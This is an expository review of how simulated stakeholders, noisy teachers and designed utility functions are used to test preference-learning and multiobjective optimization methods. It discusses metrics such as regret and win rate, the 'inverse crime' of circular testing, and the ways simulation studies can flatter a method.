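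The reference level can matter as much as the weights. With equal weights, λ = 0.6 and α = β = 5, raising the reference level from 0.4 to 0.7 reverses the order of P, Q and R. At 0.4, Q scores 0.77, R 0.64 and P 0.57, because only Q reaches the level on both attributes. At 0.7, Q falls below it on both, and the scores are 0.48 for P, 0.39 for R and 0.21 for Q.

Quadt and colleagues use four types of Stewart decision maker. Two accept most trade-offs, but one of these strongly dislikes anything below a sharp threshold. The other two have a high reference level and allow little compensation. One of them finds a broad range of results below that level about equally bad, while the other has a sharp threshold and finds any shortfall particularly bad.

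These shapes have exposed weaknesses that simpler ones missed. In *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms*, Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2021) point out that earlier simulations had relied on simple utility functions. When they tested two leading methods with a simulated decision maker whose utility function was S-shaped, neither method consistently found the most preferred option, even on standard problems with only two or three attributes.

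### A five-attribute score for hospital planning

In every formula so far, improving an attribute never lowers the score. Masti, Basciani and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins*. Their digital twin, a computer model used to help run the real system it represents, assigns COVID-19 patients from nine counties to 23 hospitals and temporary facilities. They argue that handcrafted utility functions are cumbersome to build and calibrate, and propose learning what people consider fair from pairwise comparisons instead. To test this method without people, they wrote their own utility function.

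Each plan has five attributes, all normalized: the load on the first existing facility, the load on the last facility, the load on the temporary facilities, the largest number of patients sent from one county to one facility, and the total demand served. The simulated user judges them with the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem for optimization software:

R = sum over k = 1 to 4 of [100 × (uₖ₊₁ − uₖ²)² + (1 − uₖ)²]

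where u₁ to u₅ are the attributes and lower is better. A plan with all five at 0 gets 4. Raising them all to 0.5 makes it much worse, at 26, and raising them all to 1 gives a perfect 0. The researchers also subtract up to 0.1 from every attribute, depending on a context number that might stand for the intensity of the pandemic, so the same plan can be more or less acceptable at different times. Finally, they add the plan's ordinary cost to R. That sum makes one point of R worth one unit of cost, so the choice of units affects the preference here too.

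Their method learned a simpler, bowl-shaped objective from the simulated answers and used it to choose a plan in each of 52 contexts. They counted a win when this plan had a lower total than the plan that minimized cost alone. With error-free answers, the average number of wins over seven runs rose from 48.4 with 448 comparisons to 52 with 1,344. With 30% of the answers reversed, the average ranged from 18.7 to 47.1. The learned objective achieved this even though it couldn't reproduce the Rosenbrock function exactly. But a plan chosen without considering R is easy to beat, and counting wins doesn't show how close the chosen plans came to the best available.

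The score is more complex than a weighted sum, but it is not clearly closer to a human sense of fairness. The function links each attribute to the next one on the list, so listing them in a different order would create a different preference. None of the five attributes directly compares how well the counties are served. The fifth can't distinguish between plans, because the model's constraints require every plan to serve the full demand. Masti and colleagues chose the function to mimic complex human preferences, and the experiment shows that their method can handle a complicated target. An S-shaped score is simpler, but its main feature comes from research on how people judge outcomes.

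### One fixed score or many random ones

Li and colleagues simulated the decision maker with a single Chebyshev score specified in advance. A fixed score makes an experiment easy to repeat, and it often lets the researcher work out where the best option lies and see how a method missed it. But a method may do well only because it suits that score.

Many researchers therefore draw scores at random from a family. Randomizing only the weights may add less variety than it seems to. If w₁ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Q ranks first in about 20% of draws with Chebyshev scores and about 17% with multiplicative scores. It never ranks first with weighted sums, so even a thousand stakeholders with random linear scores would not test whether a method can find options like Q.

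Quadt and colleagues also varied the shape, sampling 50 artificial decision makers for each problem using Chebyshev scores and all four Stewart types. They drew the Chebyshev weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive weights that add up to one. For the Stewart types, they picked a random non-dominated option and solved for parameters to match it.

They then compared their own method, which learns a decision tree, with an older tree method and one based on a Gaussian process. Judged by the average quality of the final set of options, the older tree method had the best average rank of the three under Chebyshev scores (1.87) but the worst under the Stewart type with a high reference level and no sharp threshold (2.38). The older method learns from the differences between two options, so it can't represent a preference in which the same gain matters a lot at one level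 and hardly at all at another. If the study had used only Chebyshev scores, the older method would have ranked first and this problem would not have shown up. When Quadt and colleagues judged each method by the single best option it found, their own ranked first under all five shapes, so that result depends much less on the choice of score.

Random draws can also produce implausible stakeholders. With two attributes and uniformly drawn weights, one draw in five puts more than 90% of the weight on a single attribute, and few town councils have priorities that lopsided. An average over all the draws gives these stakeholders as much influence as the plausible ones. It can also hide a method's failure with one type of stakeholder if the method succeeds with the rest. Quadt and colleagues avoided this by reporting the ranks for each shape separately.

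## From scores to answers, and from answers to marks

Researchers use a designed score first to generate answers and then to mark what a method learns from them. Choices at both steps can change which method ranks highest.

### Rules for answering

Most simulated stakeholders follow one of three response models. The deterministic rule always picks the option with the higher score. When the scores differ by 0.5, the logistic rule (the Bradley-Terry model) picks the higher-scoring option 62% of the time at a sensitivity of 1 and 99% of the time at a sensitivity of 10.

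SEED-SET's preference model uses the probit rule, Φ(d / (√2 × λ)), where d is the gap in score. The rule describes someone who misjudges each option's score by a random, normally distributed amount and then picks whichever looks better. λ is the standard deviation of each misjudgement, and the √2 appears because every comparison involves two of them. With λ at 1.13, this rule also gives 62% for a gap of 0.5, so it nearly matches the logistic rule at a sensitivity of 1 on close calls. The two rules differ on easy questions, such as those with a gap of 5, where the logistic program gets about one answer in 150 wrong and the probit program about one in 1,150.

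The effect of a given sensitivity depends on the scale of the scores. Lee and colleagues use a sensitivity of 1 for the noisy teacher in B-Pref, which compares short clips of a simulated robot by the total reward received in each. If one 50-step clip receives 0.01 more reward per step than another, the gap is 0.5 and the teacher picks the better clip 62% of the time. On a task that gave ten times as much reward for the same behaviour, it would do so 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues knew that reward scales differ between tasks and adjusted two of their other teachers accordingly, but they kept the sensitivity at 1 throughout, so the noisy teacher's error rate may vary widely between tasks.

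### Teachers that make mistakes

Earlier studies had mostly used error-free teachers, which Lee and colleagues considered unrealistic. Besides an error-free teacher, B-Pref has five others, each with a single departure from it so that researchers can isolate the effect:

- Stoc follows the logistic rule.
- Mistake reverses the correct answer 10% of the time, however obvious the answer is.
- Skip gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward.
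- Equal declares a tie if the two totals are close.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each step counts 10% less than the one after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

The thresholds for Skip and Equal are a tenth of the agent's current average score per clip. An agent that scores 600 over 1,000 steps averages 30 per 50-step clip, so both thresholds are 3. As the agent improves, the thresholds rise, and more small differences count as ties under Equal.

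Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE has the robot explore before the teacher answers questions, then relabels all the robot's past experience whenever the learned reward changes. Both did fairly well when the teacher answered without errors, declared ties or skipped questions, but often did badly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers.

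Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) reran PEBBLE with all six kinds of teacher in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. The figures below compare its performance with that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, which would score 1. They are averages over all of training, so slow learning lowers them even if the agent ends up performing well.

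| Task (number of answers) | Error-free | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Stoc | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking (500) | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Four-legged walking (2,000) | 0.94 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Pressing a button (10,000) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole (10,000) | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

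Mistake gave the lowest figure on every task. Stoc lowered performance about as much as Mistake on four-legged walking but much less on the other tasks, as one might expect if the same sensitivity produces different error rates across tasks. On the sweeping task, PEBBLE did better with Stoc than with error-free answers. That was probably luck, because results varied widely between runs and the order reversed when the researchers doubled the number of answers.

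Ties helped on all four tasks, though barely on the button task. This is probably because an error-free teacher that can't declare a tie has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, which pushes their learned rewards apart. Marking the clips as tied pulls those rewards together, which gives some information about the size of the gap. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE learned four-legged walking best when the teacher compared the pairs with the most uncertain predictions, even though those pairs produced more ties.

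The benefit may depend on the algorithm, however. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) also tested PEBBLE on four-legged walking, where its average return rose from 620 with error-free answers to 743 with ties and 776 with skipped questions. The average return of MRN, a rival algorithm, fell from 683 to 667 with ties and 653 with skipped questions. Each average comes from only five runs, and the runs differed widely, so this is weak evidence that ties and skipped questions hurt MRN, but there is no sign that they helped it.

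The error rate matters at least as much as the kind of error. Cheng and colleagues designed RIME to cope with wrong answers. It discards answers that its current reward model rates as improbable, and reverses those to which the model gives less than a 1-in-1,000 chance. With 10,000 answers, RIME's success rate at pressing the button was 99.9% when 10% of the answers were wrong, 92.2% at 20% and 38.8% at 30%. Doubling the number of answers raised the last figure to 80.0%. Training the model to be 95% rather than 100% confident in each answer is a simpler remedy, but it hardly helped in Cheng and colleagues' experiments or in Lee and colleagues'.

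RIME's filter is well suited to Mistake, whose errors are random and sometimes glaring. An improbable answer from a person might instead reflect something she cares about that the model doesn't capture, and reversing it would discard that information. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors closer to human ones.

### Biased and changing decision makers

Random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but biases do not. In *Machine Decision Makers as a Laboratory for Interactive EMO*, López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2015) proposed artificial decision makers for multi-objective optimization with both random errors and biases. Such a program has a true utility function but answers from a distorted version of it. It can misjudge values at random, leave out an attribute, or mix one attribute's value into another's, much as in the formula Shavarani and colleagues later used for changes of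 mind. The researcher can then mark the final recommendation with the true function.

Suppose the bus council's true score is −(5 × cost) − wait, as before, but the council overlooks the wait whenever it answers a question. It always picks the cheaper timetable, so a method that learns perfectly from its answers will recommend C, the cheapest, despite its regret of 5.5. More questions would not help, because the answers contain no information about the wait. Regret in such a test combines the method's errors with the decision maker's, so the researcher needs to know how much of it a better method could have avoided.

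If the preference changes during the test, the researcher also has to choose which version to use for marking. Suppose a budget cut raises the value of saving a million from 5 minutes of waiting to 20 minutes. D has no regret under the old score but a regret of 17 under the new one, where C scores highest. If the aim is to serve the council's current preference, only the new score matters. A researcher who wants to know how quickly a method adapts would instead track regret after every question.

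*ParetoChat* replaces the fixed answering rule with a language-model agent. Gökhan Ceyhan built ParetoChat to translate plain-language requests into settings for an optimization program. He compared it with two older methods, the reference-point method, in which the decision maker sets a target for each objective, and NIMBUS, in which she says which objectives should improve and which may get worse.

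The agent, which runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a description of the problem and a user guide for the method under test, but not the value function. It requests a solution, and a separate tool calculates the solution's value and reports it to the agent. The agent records the best solution so far and requests another, up to a limit of 15 requests. It is instructed to explore widely at first and then concentrate on promising areas. This resembles a person working out what she wants by seeing what is possible, although the value function is fixed from the start.

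Unlike a person, the agent receives an exact score for every solution, so it doesn't need to judge which of two solutions is better. Its errors come mainly from deciding what to request next. B-Pref's teachers, by contrast, can misjudge clips but never choose which clips to see. ParetoChat also runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the same model wrote and interpreted the requests in these tests, and people's requests may be harder to interpret.

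Ceyhan ran each method 120 times with linear value functions and 120 times with functions that penalize the squared distance from an ideal point. ParetoChat showed the agent 5 to 7 solutions on average, compared with 9 to 25 for the older methods. With linear functions, it found the best solution in 41 runs, compared with 42 for NIMBUS and 47 for the reference-point method. With squared distances, it found the best solution in 29 runs, compared with 38 for NIMBUS and 56 for the reference-point method.

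These figures also depend on how persistent the simulated decision maker is. On linear problems with three objectives, ParetoChat found the best solution in only one of 30 runs. When Ceyhan changed the agent's instructions to require at least 15 rounds, ParetoChat found the best solution in nine. But the agent then saw an average of 11 solutions instead of six, so ParetoChat lost part of its main advantage.

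### What the marks measure

Researchers use several marks, which support different claims.

| Mark | What it measures | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regret | The best available score minus the score of the recommended option | The recommendation is nearly as good as possible |
| Mean score | The average score of the options a method proposes | The proposals are good on average |
| Choice accuracy | The share of comparisons in which the learned model picks the higher-scoring option | The model predicts choices like those tested |
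| Rank correlation | How closely the learned order matches the true order, from −1 to 1 | The model ranks the options correctly |
| Win rate | How often a method's options beat a rival's | The stakeholder would usually prefer this method's options |
| Distance between functions | How much the learned and true functions differ over a chosen set of cases | The learned function itself is close to the true one |

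A method can do well on one mark and badly on another. Under the council's true score, a million is worth five minutes and the order is D, A, B, C. Suppose one method learns that a million is worth eight minutes and another learns one and a half minutes.

| Mark | Learned value: 8 minutes | Learned value: 1.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned order | A, D, C, B | B, D, A, C |
| Simple regret | 0.5 | 1.5 |
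| Choice accuracy | 4 of 6 pairs | 4 of 6 pairs |
| Rank correlation (Kendall's) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correlation distance | 0.59 | 0.19 |

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The correlation distance is √((1 − r) / 2), where r is the ordinary correlation between the learned and true scores, so 0 is a perfect match. The 8-minute model gives the better recommendation, but the 1.5-minute model is much closer to the true function. Most of the variation in the true scores comes from C, which is far worse than the others, and only the 1.5-minute model shows how bad it is. The 8-minute model would be the better choice for picking one of these four timetables. The distance matters more if the council might later have to choose between C and something nearly as bad.

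In reinforcement learning, measuring the distance takes an extra step, because two reward functions can look different and still rank all behaviours in the same way. For example, a researcher might add to a robot's reward when it approaches a door and subtract the same amount when it moves away. With suitable discounting, this "potential shaping" changes the reward at each step but not which behaviour is best. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, which converts both rewards to a standard form that removes shaping and then takes the correlation distance between them. The result depends on which situations the researcher includes, since two rewards may agree in common situations and differ in rare ones.

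In 2023, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues introduced STARC, a family of distances that also remove shaping, then rescale both rewards to a common size before comparing them. They proved that a STARC distance sets upper and lower limits on worst-case regret, meaning how badly an agent could do by the true reward while improving on the learned one. Such distances let researchers compare reward functions without training an agent on each. An agent's return can also be a misleading measure of a learned reward, because it can be high on an easy task even if the reward would fail elsewhere.

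### When an average needs more than an order

Suppose method X proposes two options that score 1 and 9, and method Y proposes two that both score 4.5. X has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5. Replacing every score with its square root changes the means to 2 for X and 2.12 for Y, so Y leads. Taking square roots doesn't change the order of the options, so an error-free teacher would give the same answers in both cases.

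A mean therefore depends on how far apart the researcher places the scores. Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, would not change which method has the highest mean. Other changes can, even when they keep the scores in the same order. A designed score could agree perfectly with someone's error-free choices and still not settle whether X or Y is better.

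Sometimes the order of the scores is enough to show which method did better. If X's options scored 5 and 9, its worse option would beat both of Y's, and X would have the higher mean under any scoring that preserved the order. More generally, researchers can sort each method's scores from lowest to highest and compare them position by position. If one method is at least as good at every position, its lead does not depend on the spacing between scores.

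Choice accuracy and rank correlation depend only on the order of the scores, as does the win rate when answers are error-free. X's 9 beats both of Y's options and its 1 loses to both, so X wins 50% of the comparisons before and after taking the square root of the scores. But with the logistic rule at a sensitivity of 1, taking the square root lowers X's win rate from 51% to 48%, because the chance of winning depends on the size of the gap between scores.

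*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) argues that win rate should be the central measure for generative models such as chatbots. It proves that win rate is the only kind of evaluation that meets two conditions. First, when there is only one question and each model always gives the same reply to it, a model's mark must rise with the chance that people prefer its reply to the other model's. Second, the mark must weight questions and replies by how often they occur. Choice accuracy on a stored set of comparisons fails the second condition, because the set may consist largely of replies that the model would almost never give.

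The proof holds for any increasing function of the probability of winning, so it covers a family of marks. Mean reward belongs to this family if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, but that is a strong assumption. For instance, if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model is correct only if they prefer A to C about 78% of the time.

Zhang and Ranganath's argument concerns evaluations based only on comparisons. A designed score gives a researcher more information, provided the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful. If she trusts only the order of the scores, she is in much the same position as someone who has only comparisons, and win rate is a safer choice than the mean. However, when answers are error-free, win rate treats a narrow loss and a disastrous one alike.

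### Ratios and percentages

One option can meaningfully have "twice the score" of another only if the scale has a meaningful zero as well as meaningful spacing. The bus scores are negative only because the formula subtracts cost and wait. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the timetables nor the council's choices, but it does change the ratios. Adding 40 gives D 8.5 and C 3, so D appears almost three times as good. Adding 100 instead gives 68.5 and 63, so D appears only 9% better.

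B-Pref's main mark for the walking tasks is a ratio of this kind. Lee and colleagues divide the average return of an agent trained on answers by that of an agent trained on the true reward. If the returns were 300 and 600, the ratio would be 0.5. Adding 1 to the reward at each of 1,000 steps would raise the returns to 1,300 and 1,600 and the ratio to 0.81, even if both agents behaved exactly as before. The ratio is reasonable here because rewards on these tasks cannot fall below zero, but it would mislead on a task whose zero was arbitrary.

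*ParetoChat* avoids the problem by dividing regret by the difference between the best and worst scores among the non-dominated options. Adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive number does not change this "relative value gap". It also puts stakeholders whose scores have different units on a common scale, which is necessary for averaging over many stakeholders. But it depends on the worst of the non-dominated options. With timetables A to D, recommending A gives a relative gap of 9%. Adding E, the timetable that costs 9 million and has a four-minute wait, reduces this to 3%, although A is no better than before.

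The shape of the value function also affects the relative gap. Squaring the distances makes poor solutions score much lower and compresses the differences among good ones, so the gap can shrink even when the method chooses no better. Ceyhan reports smaller gaps with squared distances than with linear functions in almost every case, and suggests that the older methods may exploit the squared-distance shape. His other mark, the chosen solution's rank among all non-dominated solutions, casts doubt on this. On the two-objective knapsack problem, NIMBUS's average gap fell from 0.96% to 0.18% while its average rank got slightly worse. ParetoChat's gap shrank and its rank got worse on all three knapsack problems.

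## When the test assumes its own answer

A method can do well on all of these measures simply because the simulated stakeholder fits the method's assumptions. If the simulated stakeholder answers from a weighted sum and the method fits a weighted sum, the evaluation does not test whether people's preferences are weighted sums. Researchers who reconstruct objects from indirect measurements ran into the same problem decades ago and named it the inverse crime.

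### The inverse crime

Solving an inverse problem means working backwards from effects to causes, for example from the echoes of a sound wave to the shape of the object that scattered it. Researchers often test a method on synthetic data. They choose a shape, calculate its echoes with a model of how waves scatter, and check whether the method recovers the shape. In a 1992 textbook, Colton and Kress used the term "inverse crime" for using the same model to calculate the echoes and to recover the shape. They warned that this makes the recovery trivial, and that the program producing the data should have "no connection" to the program that recovers the shape.

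*Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime*, a course chapter on computational imaging, splits a measurement into three parts:

measurement = what the method's model predicts + model discrepancy + noise

The discrepancy covers everything about the real measurement that the model gets wrong. A researcher who generates the data with the method's own model sets it to zero. The chapter includes a small program that recovers a curve from noisy data, once with the right model and once with a slight blur that the method ignores. The chapter describes the blurred case as harder, yet the printed error is slightly lower, 0.0189 against 0.0191. The noise has a larger effect than the blur here, and the two can partly cancel in a single run, so a mismatch can be present without raising the error.

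Wirgin says in *The inverse crime* that Colton and Kress were too harsh. One of his examples is locating a flat mirror from a wave reflected off it. Moving the mirror by half a wavelength produces an identical reflection, so a method that uses exactly the right formula finds the true position along with infinitely many false ones. That result isn't trivial, because it shows that one measurement isn't enough and that a second one at another frequency would help to single out the true position.

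He also shows what an "unconnected" model costs. Suppose the data come from a formula with a linear and a squared term, a₁p + a₂p², and the method fits only the linear term. It then returns

p + (a₂ / a₁) × p²

instead of p. If a₂ is half of a₁ and p is 0.8, the answer is 1.12, which is 40% too high. Wirgin concludes that anyone who wants an accurate recovery should ignore Colton and Kress's advice. But recovering a number that the researcher already knows is only a means of predicting how the method will do on real data, and no model fits those perfectly. If the method will be 40% out in practice, the tester needs to find that out.

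### How a preference test becomes circular

In preference learning, the simulated stakeholder can share parts of its design with the method under test. The most familiar shared part is the functional form. If both use weighted sums, the test can't show that the method misses balanced options like Q in the earlier example.

They usually share their attributes as well, so a simulated council never picks a timetable for its midnight bus, as a real one might.

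The error model is easier to overlook. Suppose a council picks the worse timetable 10% of the time, however large the difference, and compares D with A and D with C many times over. The true gaps are 0.5 and 5.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a sensitivity of 1, a 90% share of wins corresponds to a gap of 2.2. A method that assumes this model would estimate both gaps at 2.2 and rate A and C as equally good. If the simulated council had answered by the Bradley-Terry rule, the same method would have recovered both gaps correctly, and the test would not have revealed that the method fails when the error rate is constant.

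Sometimes the method receives the score itself, as one baseline did in the SEED-SET experiments. The score can also influence a method through tuning. Most methods have settings, such as how widely to explore, and a researcher who tries ten values and keeps the one with the lowest regret has consulted the true preference ten times, which no real council could make possible. Tuning on one group of simulated stakeholders and testing on another would help, but if both groups come from the same family of scores, the settings may suit only that family.

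### A simulated user with the learner's own formula

Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, provide a plain example. Their method explains the decisions of a classifier whose workings are too complex to follow. It does so with if-then rules, such as "if the cells are uniform in size and shape, the tumour is benign". Dozens of rules may fit one decision, so the user ranks a few of them and the method learns which kinds she prefers. It scores each rule as

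score = weights of the features in the rule + w₁ × support + w₂ × confirmation − w₃ × complexity

Support is the share of all cases that meet the rule's conditions and have the outcome it predicts. Confirmation measures how much more often the conditions hold when the outcome occurs than when it doesn't. Complexity is the number of conditions as a fraction of the maximum.

In the experiments, a program simulated the user. It ranked rules without error using a hidden utility function that "has the same mathematical form" as this score, with randomly drawn weights. The method looks for weights that reproduce the user's ranking exactly, and here such weights always exist because the hidden weights do so. There might be no weights that reproduce a real user's ranking, which would leave the method without a solution. These experiments can't show how often that would happen.

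The test was still useful. In a worked example about tumours, the program ranked 10 of 15 rules and the method then ranked all 15. Its ranking differs from the true one by only three swaps of neighbouring rules, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.94. The paper reports 0.41, the result of correlating the rules' identifying numbers instead of their ranks, so it appears to understate the method's success. The method's weights were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.30. It gave confirmation a weight of 0.18 and support a weight of zero, while the hidden weights were 0.003 and 0.114.

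Greco and colleagues explain that support and confirmation are often strongly correlated. In this example, every rule's confirmation is about 1.55 times its support, so no ranking of these rules could have separated the two weights, just as no single reflection could have located Wirgin's mirror. The method still identified the user's five favourite rules, including two she had not ranked. The problem hardly matters for picking rules, but it would matter a good deal to anyone who read the weights as a description of what she cares about.

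Greco and colleagues conclude that the method accurately recovers a user's implicit utility function. Their experiments support this for users who follow the formula and make no mistakes. They leave studies with human decision makers to future work.

### Why recovery tests are still necessary

Cognitive scientists regard the same kind of test as good practice. They fit models to people's choices to estimate hidden quantities, such as how fast someone learns. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) advises them to simulate choices with known values first, fit the model to those choices and compare the estimates with the known values. If the two are only weakly correlated, or the estimates are biased, either the experiment yields too little information or the code has a bug. In Wilson and Collins's experience, a bug is fairly likely.

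They demonstrate this "parameter recovery" with a simulated player who makes 1,000 choices between two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. The model has a learning rate, which determines how far each result shifts the player's estimate of a machine, and a sensitivity β like the one in the Bradley-Terry model. Across 1,000 simulated players, the estimates agreed fairly well with the true values. But β was harder to recover outside the range 1 to 10, and the estimated learning rates were worse there too. A player with a very high β nearly always picks the machine she thinks is better, so raising β further barely changes her choices.

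Whether that weakness matters depends on real people's parameter values. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating over the range found in real data where possible. *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others* did this for a model of risky choices, using values estimated from 43 participants.

Recovery tests are useful mainly because a failure has few possible causes. The method already has the right formula, attributes and error model, so the fault can't be a mismatch. It must lie in the code, the questions or the amount of data, and the researcher can fix it before involving any volunteers. A method that can't find a weighted sum when the council really has one is unlikely to do better when the council's preference is more complicated. Tests with a deliberate mismatch can't replace this check, because a poor result could come from the mismatch or from a bug.

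She learns much less from a pass. Wilson and Collins call it a "best-case scenario", since the process behind real behaviour is probably far more complex than any model of it.

### Crossing the models

A researcher can learn more by simulating data from several models and fitting all of them to each data set. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models* generated 1,250 data sets from each of four models and fitted all four models to all 5,000. A table called a confusion matrix shows how often each model fits best on the data from each generating model. Ideally, each model fits best on all the data sets it generated and on no others. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports this result.

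The table below shows how this might look for simulated councils, 100 with weighted-sum scores and 100 with multiplicative ones. The numbers are illustrative.

| Score behind the answers | Weighted sum fits best | Multiplicative fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 95 | 5 |
| Multiplicative | 40 | 60 |

When the council has a weighted sum, the comparison identifies it 95% of the time. But a researcher with real answers knows only which model fits best. A weighted sum fits best for 135 councils, and 40 of them actually have multiplicative scores, so if she concluded that a council has a weighted sum, she would be right only 70% of the time. This figure assumes that both kinds of council are equally common. *The value of confidence*, a study of how people learn without feedback, calculates both kinds of percentage for its models.

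Researchers can compare preference-learning methods with a table that reports each method's regret on each score function. Where the score function fits the method's assumptions, the cell is an ordinary recovery test. The other cells show how much regret results from a wrong assumption. Quadt and colleagues' comparison of three methods across five score shapes is a partial version of this table. Such a table can't cover kinds of preference that nobody thought to include.

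### When the stakeholder does not fit the method

Keswani and colleagues tested whether active learning still helps when its assumptions fail. An active method chooses each question based on earlier answers, so that people have to answer fewer questions. One of their two active methods chose the pair nearest its current boundary, and the other, a Bayesian method, chose the pair whose answer was expected to be most informative. The baseline chose questions at random. All three ended by fitting a linear preference.

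Each experiment used 50 simulated people, who judged cases with 3 to 15 attributes and answered between 5 and 50 questions. Keswani and colleagues then checked the fitted preference on 1,000 new comparisons. Both active methods beat random questions as long as the simulated people had stable linear preferences and made no errors.

Active learning's advantage shrank or vanished when the method assumed the wrong form. Some simulated people followed a small decision tree, with rules such as "give priority to patients over 50". With few attributes, active learning did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, though with many attributes the Bayesian method was slightly ahead after 30 questions. Other simulated people let one attribute change the importance of another, or used attributes that the method couldn't see. Active learning still helped when there were few of these complications,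 but its lead narrowed as more were added.

Changes of mind could erase the active methods' advantage or even reverse it. The Bayesian method usually recovered when there were five attributes. But with ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the run, and sometimes did worse, because they had based their questions on a preference that no longer existed. Such changes are realistic. In the kidney allocation study mentioned earlier, participants answered 60 comparisons on each of ten days, and for many of them the weights varied considerably from day to day.

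The noise results show how much the choice of error model can matter. In one version, the simulated people answered by the probit rule, which SEED-SET also assumes, and the Bayesian method kept its lead even when the noise was strong. In the other version, the weights varied at random from one question to the next, and active learning lost its advantage at almost every level of noise. A researcher who ran only the first version would have concluded that Bayesian active learning copes well with noisy answers.

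All of these people were simulated, so the experiments can't show which complications are common. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) combines simulations with real ratings. In it, evaluators rate several aspects of something, such as a hotel's location and service, and also give an overall score. The task is to learn how the overall score depends on the aspect ratings.

Researchers usually assume that an overall score is a weighted sum of ratings on separate attributes. Kitch and Shah assume only that a higher rating on one attribute never lowers the overall score. Their method can fit any function with this property but pulls the fit towards a weighted sum, using held-out data to decide how strongly. They prove that for some preferences, no weighted sum comes close, however much data the researcher has. The same is true of much more flexible formulas that transform each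 rating nonlinearly and let attributes interact. The proof doesn't show how large the error would be in practice.

They simulated three kinds of preference, with two aspects rated from 1 to 5 and between 50 and 1,000 noisy ratings. When the true preference was a weighted sum, their flexible method did about as well as linear regression. When only the lowest weighted rating counted, linear regression's average error was about 1.2 times theirs with 50 ratings and more than 13 times theirs with 1,000. Linear regression stopped improving at around 400 ratings, while their method kept improving.

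The wrong form therefore did little harm when data were scarce. This may partly explain why a plain linear utility did so well in the heart allocation study, which needed only about 40 comparisons. So a small test can miss a mismatch that would become serious with more data. Kitch and Shah's simulations also don't test what happens when their method's one assumption fails, because all three preferences satisfy it. The Rosenbrock score from the hospital study would violate that assumption.

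Fitting the wrong form of score function can also distort the weights, even if the answers contain no errors. Suppose an evaluator gives a paper 1 if it is both novel and feasible, and 0 otherwise, so the two qualities matter equally. If the data contain three papers that are only novel, one that is only feasible and one that is both, the best-fitting weighted sum without a constant gives novelty a weight of 1/7 and feasibility 3/7. Feasibility looks three times as important only because more papers in the sample lack feasibility than lack novelty. Kitch and Shah prove that an unbalanced sample can even reverse the order of importance.

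On real hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, the method improved predictions only modestly. For 2019, the average squared error on held-out reviews fell by about 12%, from 0.245 to 0.217. But most of that error came from variation that no function of this kind could have predicted. The avoidable part fell by 69%, from 0.041 to 0.013. On three other sets of hotel reviews, total error fell by about 8% and avoidable error by 54 to 61%. When people's ratings are noisy, a wrong formula can therefore predict held-out ratings almost as well as a better one.

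Kitch and Shah also examined 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Of the settings they tried, the one with no pull towards a weighted sum did best on held-out data, and a purely linear formula did worst. An extra point for one aspect raised the overall score by about 0.4 when the other aspects had low ratings and by about 1.2 when they had high ones. A simulated reviewer with a linear score would not reproduce this pattern, and a linear method tested on that reviewer would look better than it should.

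### Freedom to choose the test

Researchers can also arrive at a flattering test by trying several and keeping the one with the best results. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, demonstrated this with AINET, a prediction method they invented for the purpose. AINET modifies the elastic net, an established technique, in a way that sounds sensible but should not help on the data they planned to simulate. When they followed their registered plan for comparing it with existing methods, AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net and no better than ordinary logistic regression.

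They then set out to make AINET look good. First they changed how they simulated the data, adding a curved effect and conditions in which only a few variables mattered. AINET now beat logistic regression in some conditions with little data. Next they removed the elastic net from the comparison. Finally they reported only a favourable selection of conditions and competing methods. AINET appeared to be an improvement, although they had not changed the method or invented any results.

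Pawel and colleagues list many other ways to get the same effect. A researcher can tune her own method carefully while leaving its rivals at their default settings, switch to a different performance measure after seeing the results, or add runs until her method leads. When runs are slow and she can do only a few, even the choice of random seed may matter. They stress that honest researchers do such things without realizing it, and that simulations are especially vulnerable because repeating one under new conditions takes almost no effort.

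Designed scores add to this freedom because the researcher's formula determines both the answers and the marks. Suppose her method is no better than its rival, and she can choose among five score shapes and four ways of marking the results, for 20 combinations. If each combination independently had a 5% chance of showing a convincing but spurious lead, she would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. Real combinations overlap, so her chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

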